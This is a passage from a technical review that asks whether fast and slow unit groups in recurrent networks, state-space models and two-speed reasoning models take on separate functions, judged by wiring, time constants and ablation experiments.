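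Paine and Tani argue that evolution failed to find the helpful bottleneck in the fully connected network because many weights would have had to be exactly zero by coincidence. The 2004 paper encodes each weight as one of 32 evenly spaced values from −5 to 5, and zero is not among them (the nearest are −0.16 and 0.16). If the 2005 study used the same encoding, no weight could be exactly zero, and the fully connected network could only approximate a bottleneck.

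### One wiring at several speeds

Ichikawa and Kaneko (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Facilitated by Modular Neural Networks with Different Time Scales*, varied wiring and speed independently. In their task, a program draws a true value from a bell-shaped distribution at every step, adds noise, and gives the network the noisy observation s. The network has to estimate the true value. If the distribution has mean μ and variance σ², and the noise has variance ν², the best estimate is

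w·s + (1 − w)·μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

With σ² = 0.25 and ν² = 0.2, the observation gets a weight of 0.56 and the mean a weight of 0.44. The network isn't given μ or σ², so it has to infer them from earlier observations. These inferred values are its prior, its estimate of the distribution before the next observation arrives. The distribution has a 3% chance of changing at each step, so it lasts about 33 steps on average.

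Ichikawa and Kaneko give 150 of the network's units a time constant of 1 and set the time constant of the other 50 between 1 and 100. In the modular version, only the 150 main units connect to the input and output, and the other 50 form a submodule that exchanges signals with them. In the version without modules, all 200 units connect to the input, to the output and to each other. The modular version has about 8% fewer weights, so any advantage it has can't be due to a larger size.

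The modular networks came closer to the best estimate than the others. Slowing the 50 units improved accuracy with either wiring, and the most accurate networks had modular wiring and a submodule time constant of 5 to 10.

Ichikawa and Kaneko also ran the control that was missing in 2008, a network in which both groups were slow. The error was larger with a time constant of 10 everywhere than with 1 everywhere. Giving all the units a long memory therefore does harm on this task, presumably because slow main units blur the current observation with earlier ones just when the network needs the current one.

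To locate the prior, they replaced one module's state with the state it would have had under a different distribution, left the other module alone, and measured how much the output changed. This disturbs the network less than silencing a module does, because each module stays in a state that occurs in normal operation.

| Time constant of the submodule | Where a substituted state changed the estimate |
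|---|---|
| 1 | about equally in both modules |
| 2 to 10 | mostly in the submodule, most clearly at 5 and 10 |
| 100 | substantially in the main module again |

The wiring was the same in all these networks, so the difference in speed must have moved the prior into the submodule. No other experiment supports the second view as clearly. This experiment also shows that a group can update too slowly, because with a time constant of 100, the submodule still holds traces of distributions that ended long before.

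Decoding gave a compatible but less clear result. Ichikawa and Kaneko trained a linear decoder to predict the spread of the distribution from the submodule's activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, it scored 0.68 when the submodule's time constant was 10 and −0.03 when it was 1. The distribution's mean was less exclusive to the slow submodule, since the main module's activity also varied roughly with it.

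The slow submodule is about as far from closed as a group can be, because it receives all its information about the observations through the fast units, yet it still had a function of its own. But the researchers reported the substitution test only for networks with the modular wiring. For the networks with fixed speeds and no modules, they reported accuracy but not where the prior was, so they did not show that fixed speeds alone would have been enough.

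### When training chooses the speeds

The researchers came closer to an answer by making the time constants trainable. This network had 80 units, no modules, and time constants that started near 2. During training, the units split into a fast set, with time constants near 1, and a slow set, with time constants near 10. By the end, the prior was mainly in the slow set. The input and output connected much more strongly to the fast units than to the slow ones, roughly the modular wiring the researchers had imposed before.

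This result is hard to attribute to either wiring or speed, because the two developed together. The connections between fast and slow units were stronger on average than the other recurrent connections. Chotibut and colleagues found that the return path was nearly lost in their trained networks, but here the functions separated without that loss.

The result also contrasts with the multi-head networks of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, where training reduced the time constants to the minimum. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a leaky unit is well suited to averaging noisy numbers but not to remembering exactly which digits arrived.

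Quax, D’Asaro and van Gerven (2020), in *Adaptive time scales in recurrent neural networks*, gave every unit two trainable speeds, one for the current it receives and one for its firing rate:

I(t) = (1 − α) I(t−1) + α (W r(t−1) + U x(t))

r(t) = (1 − β) r(t−1) + β f(I(t))

Here I is the current, r the firing rate, x the input and f a squashing function. The rate constants α and β are the inverses of time constants measured in steps. Every unit in the basic network can connect to every other, so the wiring doesn't assign different speeds to different parts of the network.

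Quax and colleagues generated their training data with a network of the same kind whose rate constants they knew, so they could check the learned values against the true ones. The trained networks recovered the timescales of the data, and they developed a hierarchy of timescales when the data contained several. Using data from a matching network favors the method, but the result still suggests that learned speeds partly reflect the data, and that fast and slow units in a trained network may reflect the structure of the task.

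Depth can also make units slower. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* (2026) examines networks modeled on a series of visual areas in the brain. Responses to stimuli became slower from area to area even in untrained networks, but the areas' own background fluctuations became slower in the same order only when the units were leaky and the network had learned its task. Whether the wiring or the time constants set an area's speed therefore depends on whether one measures its responses to stimuli or its background fluctuations.

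### Feedback between layers

The gated feedback network of Chung and colleagues has neither fixed speeds nor forbidden connections. It stacks several recurrent layers, and each layer receives the previous state of every layer, including those above it. For layer j, with ordinary tanh units,

hⱼ(t) = tanh( Wⱼ hⱼ₋₁(t) + Σ gᵢⱼ Uᵢⱼ hᵢ(t−1) )

The sum runs over all layers i, and h₀ is the external input. Each gate gᵢⱼ is a single number between 0 and 1 that scales everything passing from layer i to layer j. The network computes each gate at every step from the input to layer j and the previous states of all the layers. A gate's value depends on the whole network even when it is near 0, so no layer runs independently of the others.

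An ordinary stack of recurrent layers is also wired one way, but in the opposite direction from a clockwork network's wiring. Signals only go up, so the bottom layer doesn't depend on the layers above it. Chung and colleagues expect higher layers to work on coarser timescales. If they do, the fastest layer is the one that can be followed separately.

They tested what the downward connections add by training networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks in the first three rows had about the same number of weights. The scores are in bits per character, and lower is better.

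| Network | tanh units | Gated recurrent units | LSTM units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 1.937 | 1.883 | 1.887 |
| Stack of three layers | 1.892 | 1.871 | 1.868 |
| Gated feedback, three layers | 1.949 | 1.855 | 1.842 |
| Feedback with all gates fixed at 1 | – | – | 1.854 |

With LSTM units, feedback improved the result by 0.026 bits, or 1.4%. Slightly more than half of this gain remained when the gates were fixed at 1, so that share came from the extra connections themselves and the rest from controlling them. With tanh units, feedback made the result worse. Two-way coupling between layers therefore does not always help, and when it does help on this task, the gain is modest.

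Chung and colleagues suggest that the gates let layers develop different timescales. They measured prediction error and training speed, but did not measure how fast each layer's activity changed or what information it carried.

### A slow group that updates at every step

Neverova and colleagues kept the clockwork network's one-way wiring and changed only its schedule. In their dense clockwork network, a group with clock period T consists in effect of T staggered copies with shared weights, one of which updates at each step. In the notation used earlier for the clockwork network, the rule becomes

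xᵢ(t) = φ( Σ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t−Tᵢ) + Vᵢ u(t) )

The sum still runs over group i and the slower groups, so the same blocks of weights are zero and the proof of closure still applies. The only difference is that a group's state must now include its stored past values.

The slowness disappears. Suppose a group has a period of 4 and the input contains a single pulse at step 1. The pulse can affect the group at steps 1, 5 and 9 but not in between, because the values in between belong to other copies. The group's activity can depend on inputs from far in the past, yet it can change completely from one step to the next. One-way wiring still keeps the group closed, even though its activity need not be slow.

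The new schedule raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points on both phone recognition and gesture recognition, with the same number of weights. When the researchers used the networks to verify a phone's user, the average of the two error rates (rejecting the right person and accepting the wrong one) fell from 21.9% to 20.5%, compared with 22.5% for a plain recurrent network.

Neverova and colleagues did not train a network with one-way wiring and every period set to 1, or one with clocks and full wiring. Without those controls, it is impossible to tell how much of the standard clockwork network's advantage over the plain one comes from the wiring and how much from the clocks.

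### Channels with no recurrent links to each other

In the extreme case of the first view, a network has no cross-connections, so each unit is a closed group. State-space models, a family of recurrent networks used for long sequences, come close to this. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) point out that two well-known examples, S4D and Mamba, have diagonal recurrence matrices, in which the only nonzero weights connect a unit to itself. Their own memory network, SITH-RNN, also has a diagonal recurrence matrix.

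With a fixed decay aᵢ between 0 and 1, channel i follows

hᵢ(t) = aᵢ hᵢ(t−1) + bᵢ x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input and bᵢ an input weight. No other channel appears on the right-hand side. Starting from zero and applying the rule repeatedly gives

hᵢ(t) = bᵢ ( x(t) + aᵢ x(t−1) + aᵢ² x(t−2) + … )

The input and these two numbers are enough to compute everything the channel will do. There are also no loops to change its speed, so after a pulse it decays with exactly the time constant the designer gave it, unlike either unit in the earlier example of two-way coupling.

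But a closed channel may carry very little information that its neighbors don't. In each layer of SITH-RNN, every feature of the input feeds 50 channels with time constants from 1 to 81, each about 9% longer than the one before. If the input is a stream of independent random numbers, the formula for two unconnected leaky units gives a correlation of about 0.999 between neighboring channels and 0.23 between the fastest and the slowest. Almost any adjacent pair would therefore fail the decoding test, even though all 50 channels pass the closure test.

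Comparing channels also makes them useful, because the differences between them carry the information about when something happened. Suppose a channel has a time constant of 10 and an input weight of 1. Its value is 0.37 if a pulse of size 1 arrived ten steps ago, and also if a pulse of size 0.37 has just arrived. A second channel with a time constant of 20 would be at 0.61 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Neither channel alone can distinguish a strong old event from a weak new one, but the two together can. SITH-RNN uses this by applying a learned pattern of seven weights, which add up to zero, across neighboring channels. After a pulse, the outputs peak one after another, each marking a different time since the event.

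### Where the mixing returns

After this step, SITH-RNN combines the features, takes a maximum over all the time constants, and passes the result to the next layer. Every channel in the second layer, fast or slow, therefore receives signals shaped by both fast and slow channels in the first. The closed sets are the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. Each contains both fast and slow channels, and the network's slow channels alone do not form a closed set.

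Sarkar and Howard studied the layers of SITHCon, a feedforward relative of this network. Every layer had the same range of time constants. They trained it on a toy language in which three letters make a word, three words make a sentence, and so on up to sequences of 81 letters. Then they shuffled the input in blocks of different lengths and recorded the block length at which each layer's response pattern lost half its similarity to the original. This length rose from about one letter in the first layer to somewhat more than 81 in the fourth. Individual units in the first layer responded to letters, while units in the fourth responded to particular long sequences.

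Every layer in this network had the same set of time constants, so a layer's position determined how much context it used. That favors wiring over speed as the explanation. However, these measurements describe each layer's combined output, so they don't show what a channel with a time constant of 1 carries that one with a time constant of 81 doesn't.

Decay rates that depend on the input can also reintroduce mixing. Mamba computes its decay from the layer's current input, so a channel no longer has a fixed speed, and an input feature that the channel doesn't store can determine how quickly the stored feature decays. The channel is still closed in the sense used here, because its next state depends only on its own state and the input.

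In a gated recurrent unit, the leak depends on the previous state of all the units as well as on the input, so closure fails. Zhong, Cangelosi and Ogata (2017), in *Toward Abstraction from Multi-modal Data*, trained networks that combine such a gate with a fixed time constant τ. Rearranging their update rule gives

h(t) = h(t−1) + (z/τ)( v(t) − h(t−1) )

where v(t) is the new content and z is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The unit's effective time constant is τ/z, so the assigned value is only a minimum. A unit assigned a τ of 1 is as slow as one with a τ of 20 whenever its gate is at 0.05. A designer who calls this group "fast" has only said that it *can* be fast.

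### What removing the fast-to-slow connections costs

How much the slow group loses without connections from the fast units depends first on how else it can get information. In Ichikawa and Kaneko's modular network, the submodule has no input of its own, so without those connections it would receive no observations and could not form a prior. In Paine and Tani's maze, cutting the connections barely affected the upper level, which received the goal at the start and needed nothing more. The connections matter when the slow group has to learn something from the sequence as it unfolds. A clockwork network gives its slow groups the raw input, so they don't lose all information, but they can't use anything the fast groups have computed from it.

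Performance comparisons are informative only if the networks are similar in size, and size can be matched in more than one way. Matching the number of weights gives the sparser network extra units, as in the 2014 speech experiment. In the phone study, the clockwork networks had 1,000 recurrent units and the plain network had 894.

Matching the number of units instead can be even more misleading. Chung and colleagues also trained a gated feedback network with as many LSTM units as the ordinary stack, and it scored 1.789 bits, an improvement of 0.079. Two thirds of that improvement disappears when the networks have equal numbers of weights. In a second task, predicting the output of short computer programs, they matched only units, so the advantage they found there is weaker evidence about the effect of feedback. The 2017 comparison by Zhong and colleagues has the same problem. Their gated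 and ungated networks had equal numbers of units and identical time constants, but a gated layer needs about three times as many weights.

Ichikawa and Kaneko's comparison is fairer, since the modular network performed better with fewer weights. Sarkar and Howard report a much larger saving. SITH-RNN used less than 0.05% of the weights of a generic linear network and classified every sequence correctly, even when they slowed the input by a factor of up to 729. The generic network learned the original speed but failed at others. However, the generic network also lacked the step that takes a maximum over time constants, so cross-connections were only one of several differences between the two. Performance improved as Sarkar and Howard added their constraints one at a time, which suggests that removing recurrent links within a feature did no harm on this task.

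The restriction must hurt performance on other tasks. A single channel that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even needs two states that swap whenever a 1 arrives. They can't swap, because multiplying both by the same positive decay and adding the same input leaves the larger one larger. This is true even if the decay depends on the input, as long as it stays positive. Stacking layers may get around this for sequences of limited length, but Knorozova and Ronca's result about cascades of tanh units, which have the same loop-free arrangement, suggests that depth alone will not remove the limit. The multi-head networks of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues solved their parity task with the recurrent connections that a diagonal layer leaves out.

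## Whether a group's activity shows what the group does

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network at every step and try to infer what a slow group does from its activity. Much of the evidence from the 2008 robot network was of this kind. Three studies of networks with fast and slow units also removed units and measured what went wrong. In the simplest of the three, removing the units with weaker signals did more harm than removing those with stronger signals.

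### Weaker signals, more damage

Kurikawa (2025), in *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity*, trained networks of 200 hidden units, 160 with a time constant of 1 and 40 with a time constant of 10. All hidden units, including the slow ones, can connect to each other and directly to the input and output. The context arrives through the input, like all other information. Both choices avoid features that made the 2008 experiment hard to interpret.

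In each trial, the network receives a context signal and then two sensory cues, one after the other. If the cues match, it must activate its first output in context 1 and its second output in context 2. It therefore has to hold both the context and the first cue until the second cue arrives. Training worked best with a slow time constant of about 10, and no network learned the task when all the time constants were 1. (As in the 2008 sweep, making the speeds equal also shortened the slow units' memory.)

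Kurikawa measured how strongly a unit encodes the context by taking the largest difference, at any moment in the trial, between its average activity in the two contexts. This difference was about 0.8 for fast units and 0.5 for slow ones, out of a possible 2. The fast units also encoded the first cue, the second cue and the decision more strongly.

Part of this gap follows from the time constants alone. If an input drives units toward a change of 1 for five steps, a unit with τ = 1 makes the whole change, while a unit with τ = 10 changes by only 0.41. The measure also uses the peak difference, so a one-step burst counts as much as an equally large difference that lasts the whole trial, although only the second is useful as a memory. Nor does the measure show how accurately the context can be decoded from single trials. A difference of 0.5 that appears in every trial identifies the context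 perfectly, while a difference of 0.8 between two averages may not if single trials vary a lot.

Kurikawa then chose ten units at random from either the fast or the slow group and fixed their activity at zero throughout the trial. In every network, the error rose more when the ten units came from the slow group. The proposed explanation is that fast units encode signals briefly and pass them to the slow units, which retain them.

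However, ten units are a quarter of the slow group and only a sixteenth of the fast group. If the two groups contributed equally to the task, each slow unit would contribute four times as much as each fast one, and the experiment would probably have the same result. It shows that the average slow unit matters more than the average fast unit, but not that the slow group matters more than the fast group. A fair comparison of the groups would also have silenced 40 fast units, a quarter of the fast group. The experiment also doesn't test whether signals pass from fast units to slow ones, since the slow units could get them directly from the input.

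The two groups also became closer in speed. Their time constants were 10 for the slow units and 1 for the fast ones, but when Kurikawa fitted an exponential curve to each unit's autocorrelation, the average timescales were about 38 and 23, a less than twofold difference. Training still preserved more of a difference than Stern and colleagues found in random networks, where it was negligible. Kurikawa attributes the narrowing mainly to the timing of the task, which is the same for all units.

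The measured timescale of the slow units at τ = 10 is uncertain, because it is 38 in one result and 59 in another, with no explanation of the difference. The second value comes from a comparison of slow time constants of 5, 10 and 20, for which Kurikawa reports timescales of 33, 59 and 66. If 59 is right and the fast units stay at 23, the ratio of slow to fast timescales is 2.6 instead of 1.7. Both ratios are far below 10, so the main conclusion holds, but the size of the remaining gap between the groups is unclear.

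### Equal groups in a language model

An older experiment, reported in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020), avoided the problem of unequal shares. It used networks that predict the next word of a text. They are small and long outdated as language models, but the experiment is still one of the clearest tests in which units with assigned speeds are silenced.

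An LSTM unit keeps a memory c, which it updates by

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) v(t)

Here v is the new content, and the forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1. Both gates depend on the current word and on the other units. If the input stops and one ignores the other units, the forget gate settles at a value that depends on a single number, its bias b. The memory then fades with a timescale of

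T = 1 / ln(1 + e^(−b))

A timescale of 10 words requires a b of 2.25, which gives a forget gate value of 0.905. Mahto and colleagues chose b separately for each unit and kept it fixed during training. In the 1,150-unit middle layer of their three-layer model, 80% of the timescales were below 20 words and the rest ranged up to thousands. The statistical dependence between two words in a text falls roughly as a power of the distance between them, so the researchers chose timescales for which the units' exponential decays add up to such a power law.

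They compared this model with an ordinary LSTM by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is in effect choosing between. Lower is better. The table shows the results for the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, split by how often each word occurs in the training data.

| Occurrences of the word | Ordinary LSTM | Assigned timescales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | +0.3% |
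| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | −2.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | −4.4% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | −6.7% |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 | −2.8% |

The gain was largest for rare words. This fits earlier findings that rare words depend more on distant context, such as the topic of the text, while common words like *the* depend mostly on their neighbors. The larger gain doesn't show that the slow units are responsible, because the whole network trained differently once its timescales were fixed.

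Mahto and colleagues therefore sorted the units of the middle layer by assigned timescale, split them into 23 groups of 50, and set the output of one group at a time to zero. Silencing units with timescales of 20 to 300 words did the most harm to the prediction of rare words. Units with timescales of 5 to 10 words mattered most for words that occur 1,000 to 10,000 times, and the fastest units, with timescales below one word, mattered most for the most common words. (Their description also lists words that occur 1,000 to 10,000 times among those that depend on the slow units, probably a mistake for 100 to 1,000.) The pattern was similar in a model trained on Wikipedia articles and in one retrained with older software.

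This result comes close to a double dissociation, and the groups were the same size. It also supports the second view, because the units' roles differed according to their speeds even though units within a layer can all influence each other and had no separate wiring. But word frequency is only a rough measure of how much distant context a word needs, and the test doesn't show whether the slow units held the topic, the style or something else.

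The assigned speeds also seem to have survived training better than in Kurikawa's networks. The timescales that Mahto and colleagues estimated from the trained model correlated strongly with the assigned ones. This check is weak, because they calculated the estimates from the average value of each forget gate, which leaves out information that travels through other units and back. In a better check that accounts for these connections, they removed a word from the text and measured how long the resulting difference lasted in the memory cells. It lasted longer in groups with longer assigned timescales.

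Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on a much larger model in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave a Mamba language model with 7 billion weights a list of simple facts, such as who likes whom, and then asked about one of them. Channels in Mamba models have no fixed speed, so it has to be measured while the model runs. The researchers picked out the channels that retained most of their early contents until the end of the list. In the three layers with the most such channels, they set these channels' decay factors to zero at the step where the first fact arrived, which kept the channels from carrying that fact forward. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

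This method is more precise than silencing a unit for a whole text, because the channels keep working after the interruption. But the result follows partly from how Airlangga and colleagues chose the channels. Channels that keep their early contents were already the most likely to hold information about the first fact, since it can hardly last in channels that lose theirs. Still, the experiment shows that a small number of channels carry most of this memory. *LongMamba* (2025) uses the same division: it extends the memory of the slow channels to handle longer texts and leaves the fast ones unchanged.

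### Who makes a rhythm and who merely follows it

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) studies 20 networks whose time constants are learned during training. Each network has 100 leaky units, and its output is their average activity. A 0.1-second pulse specifies which of four rhythms the network should produce, and the network must then sustain that rhythm for several seconds without further input. The training score depends only on how much of the output's power lies in the right frequency range, so it does not constrain how the network produces the rhythm.

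All the time constants started at 50 milliseconds, and training shortened most of them, to a median of 13.5 milliseconds. The researchers then compared each unit's time constant with how strongly it oscillated in each rhythm. They also froze the slowest or fastest tenth of the units by holding each unit at its average activity for that rhythm. The table gives the average correlation over the 20 networks and the median share of the rhythm's power that remained after freezing.

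| Rhythm | Correlation of time constant with amplitude | Power left, slowest 10% frozen | Power left, fastest 10% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta, 4–7 Hz | −0.15 | little or none | little or none |
| Alpha, 8–13 Hz | −0.43 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Beta, 14–29 Hz | −0.68 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Gamma, 30–50 Hz | −0.82 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The correlations alone are weak evidence of which units produce a rhythm. A leaky unit weakens any fast oscillation it receives, so slow units will have small amplitudes in a fast rhythm whatever their role. Without the squashing function, a unit with τ = 5 ms keeps 99% of the amplitude of a 5 Hz input and 67% of a 40 Hz input. A unit with τ = 72 ms, the typical longest time constant in these networks, keeps 41% and 6%. A strong negative correlation for gamma would therefore appear even if the fast units were only following a rhythm generated elsewhere.

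The freezing test shows that the two fast rhythms, beta and gamma, depend on the fastest units. Freezing the oscillations of the ten fastest units eliminated both rhythms, while freezing those of the slowest 40 left half of the gamma power. Yamaguti and Nakamura add that they applied the freezing from the start of each interval, so the fast units may be needed to start these rhythms as well as to keep them going. Freezing any tenth of the units, including a random tenth, removed most or all of the theta rhythm. Theta therefore depends on units of every speed, and freezing can't assign it to either group.

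### Freezing compared with zeroing

When Yamaguti and Nakamura set the slow units to zero instead of freezing them, this badly disrupted the beta and gamma rhythms. The slow units therefore appear important to gamma when tested by zeroing but nearly irrelevant when tested by freezing.

A unit's activity consists of a steady level plus its variation around that level. Zeroing removes both, while freezing removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain why two ways of disabling parts of a language model measure different kinds of importance.

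A unit with a steady output can still affect a rhythm, because its level affects how strongly other units respond. Suppose a slow unit has a constant output of 0.8, which reaches a fast unit through a weight of 1, and the fast unit's other inputs average −0.8. The fast unit's average total input is then zero, where the tanh function is steepest and a small oscillation passes through at full strength. Freezing the slow unit at 0.8 changes nothing for the fast unit. Setting the slow unit to zero shifts the fast unit's average input to −0.8, where the slope is 0.56, so the oscillation passes through at little more than half strength.

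Yamaguti and Nakamura found this kind of dependence in a network that used mostly the same units for beta and gamma. The average activity of units differed between the two rhythms throughout the network, even in slow units that barely oscillated. The researchers kept all the weights and time constants fixed and changed only the slopes, from those set by the beta averages to those set by the gamma averages. This moved the predicted frequency from the beta range into the gamma range, so average activity helps determine which fast rhythm the network produces.

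The freezing test can make the slow group look unnecessary even if that group stores the choice of rhythm. The experimenters held each slow unit at its average for the rhythm they had requested, so the rest of the network still received a signal for that rhythm. Freezing the slow units at their beta averages while requesting gamma could show whether the group stores the choice. Ichikawa and Kaneko used a substitution test of this kind and located the prior in the slow submodule.

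The same uncertainty affects the other two studies, by Kurikawa and by Mahto and colleagues, because both set units' activity to zero. A slow unit that holds the context throughout a trial stays at a steady level far from zero. Setting it to zero could disrupt the fast units even if they needed only a constant input from it, not information about the context. Fixing each unit at its average activity over both contexts would remove that information but keep the constant input.

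Disabling units by setting them to zero can have a different effect from setting them to an average activation, depending on the network. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used each method to disable the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical rules in seven language models. In five of the models, where average activity was close to zero, the harm done by the two methods correlated at 0.99 or higher across the rules. In GPT-2, where averages often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. A researcher can therefore check the units' averages first to see whether the two methods are likely to disagree.

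Both methods have side effects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that almost any replacement value puts a network into a combination of states that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar combination rather than from the loss of what the unit carried.

Freezing also offers a looser form of the closure test. None of the groups in these networks is closed, because the weights run in both directions. But the fast units could keep up much of the gamma rhythm without moment-to-moment signals from the slowest 40% of the network, as long as they received the right constants in their place. Similarly, the lower level of Paine and Tani's maze robot could steer with the bottleneck neurons held at fixed values. A researcher could study such a fast group separately by holding the slow group's output constant, as long as the values come from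 the complete network.

### Present in the units, absent from the output

When a network switched from the alpha rhythm to the beta rhythm, alpha vanished from its output. In 7 of the 20 networks, the units themselves had mostly stopped oscillating at the alpha frequency. In the other 13, they continued. In one of these, the average alpha amplitude of the units roughly doubled after the switch, but their phases had shifted so that the oscillations cancelled when the output layer averaged them. (If one unit rises exactly as another falls, their average stays flat.)

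The output contains almost no alpha, but a classifier trained on any one of those units could easily detect it, and an observer might conclude that the network was producing or using it. To find out whether the output uses something that the units carry, a researcher has to look at how the output combines the units. Yamaguti and Nakamura made this simple by giving every unit equal weight. The score also encouraged such solutions because it depended only on the average.

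A unit's activity is only a moderate predictor of its importance. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.66 between how active a unit is and how much the network relies on it, and finds many highly active units that hardly matter. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a gap between what can be decoded from the activity of two-speed reasoning models and what the models use.

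*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) describes a network in which a unit's speed was a better guide to its importance than its pattern of activity. The network had 50 units and was trained to judge time intervals. The researchers could remove about 20 of the fastest-oscillating units with little loss of accuracy, but not the slow ones. Some units became active one after another, as if marking the passing time, but the two units whose individual removal reduced accuracy most were not among them. Removing any single unit did little damage, so the task seems to depend on several units that can stand in for each other.

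### Functions that don't follow the boundaries between units

All these tests assume that the right things to compare are sets of units. Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks show why this may fail for speed. The researchers calculated how small disturbances fade near a state where the network would stay put if nothing pushed it. The slowest fading pattern had a typical relaxation time of 211 ms, while the longest time constant of any unit was typically 72 ms. In 18 of the 20 networks, the pattern was slower than every unit in it. Like the 109-step mode in the earlier example of two coupled units, this slowness comes from the connections, so an observer who looked for it in the units with the longest time constants would miss its source. (The calculation applies close to that one state, and the network normally oscillates some distance away from it.)

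Functions can be spread over units in the same way. Suppose one task uses the sum of two units' activities and another uses their difference. Silencing either unit damages both tasks, so the tasks look inseparable. But removing the sum while keeping the difference would damage only the first task.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that need quite different computations, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each method by how selectively it damaged each task in turn, subtracting for damage to the other task. In networks with tanh units, silencing sets of units scored 0.00. Removing combinations of units scored 0.37 when the combinations had to be at right angles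 to each other and 0.47 when they did not. In networks with a different activation function, silencing units scored 0.59, so the choice of function affects whether single units specialize.

Kurikawa's networks and Yamaguti and Nakamura's also use tanh. If silencing either the fast group or the slow group impairs every function, the network may still separate its functions, with each one using its own set of units from both groups. A failed double dissociation between fast and slow units therefore shows only that the functions aren't divided by speed, and is weak evidence that they are mixed.

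### What a single trained network can show

The 20 networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura had the same design, task and training score, and differed only in their random starting weights. In every network, the fastest third of the units had the strongest connections among themselves, and fast units dominated the gamma rhythm. Other results varied widely. The correlation between the units' amplitudes in beta and in gamma ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks used largely the same units for both rhythms, while others relied more on different units for each.

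Alpha disappears through one mechanism in 13 of the networks and through another in 7, so a small sample can mislead. Someone who trained and analyzed a single network would describe one mechanism correctly and have no hint that the other existed. Even three networks would all show the same mechanism about a third of the time. Yamaguti and Nakamura warn against drawing conclusions from single runs for this reason. Their warning applies to several results about fast and slow groups, including the removal test by Namikawa and colleagues, which rested on selected examples. Kurikawa's silencing result is stronger in this respect because it held in every network.

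The theta correlation also depends on the starting time constants. When Yamaguti and Nakamura trained further networks whose time constants started either at 200 ms or spread between 5 and 300 ms, the theta correlation went from −0.15 to about −0.5, while the gamma correlation hardly changed. A negative correlation means that the slower units oscillated less, which suggests the opposite of Yamaguti and Nakamura's interpretation that a network uses slow units for slow rhythms when it has them. A simpler explanation is that these networks kept more very slow units, and a unit with τ = 200 ms reproduces a 5 Hz input at only 16% of its amplitude.

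How much trained networks differ depends on the task and on whether one compares their activity or their weights. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, stopping each at about the same error. Networks trained on harder versions of a task had more similar activity over time but less similar weights. A finding about a slow group's activity may therefore hold in other networks trained on the same hard task, even if a finding about its learned connections does not. A clockwork network's slow groups are closed in every run, because the designer sets the zero weights. But if training has weakened a return path, as in the networks Chotibut and colleagues analyzed, that path has to be checked in each network. Huang and colleagues also found that larger networks resembled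 each other more in both activity and weights, so the variety among networks of 100 units may overstate the variety among bigger ones.

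## Whether the slow module has a role of its own in two-speed reasoning models

A slow group can be useful for processing a sequence because some features of the sequence change slowly. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, usually called HRM, that uses a fast and a slow module to solve a single puzzle. The puzzle stays the same while the modules work on it, so "time" here means steps of computation, and any difference between the modules' roles has to come from how they work out the answer.

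### Two modules and one puzzle

Write fast(i) and slow(i) for the states of the two modules at step i, and x for the encoded puzzle. The fast module updates at every step and the slow module at every T-th step:

fast(i) = F( fast(i−1), slow(i−1), x )

slow(i) = S( slow(i−1), fast(i) ) if T divides i

slow(i) = slow(i−1) otherwise

F and S are transformers, networks that update the numbers for each position in the puzzle using the numbers for all the other positions. They have the same four-layer design but separate weights. Each state holds 512 numbers per position, or about 41,000 for a Sudoku grid.

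The slow module is a clocked group with period T. Neither module is closed, because each takes input from the other. In a clockwork network, the slow groups are closed because the coupling is one-way. The two modules also differ in more than speed. Only the fast module receives the puzzle and only the slow module feeds the output layer, so the slow module depends on the fast one for all its information about the puzzle.

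The released version uses T = 2 and runs two cycles per pass, so each pass has four fast updates and two slow ones. The timescale ratio is therefore only 2, a value at which Yamashita and Tani's robot network did poorly. The model can repeat the pass up to 16 times, carrying both states over.

HRM has 27 million weights, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task on about 1,000 examples. The tasks were to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles, find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applying it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, higher than several much larger language models of the time.

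Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, write each module's input as a sum. The next fast state is F(fast + slow + x), and the next slow state is S(fast + slow). The fast module receives only the total, so if a number is 3 in the fast state and 1 in the slow state, swapping them doesn't change the next fast state. The difference between the states appears one step later, when the fast value has been replaced but the slow value remains. The slow state's role in the equations is therefore to stay in the sum for T steps, but the equations don't determine what it represents.

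### The evidence from 2025 that the modules differ

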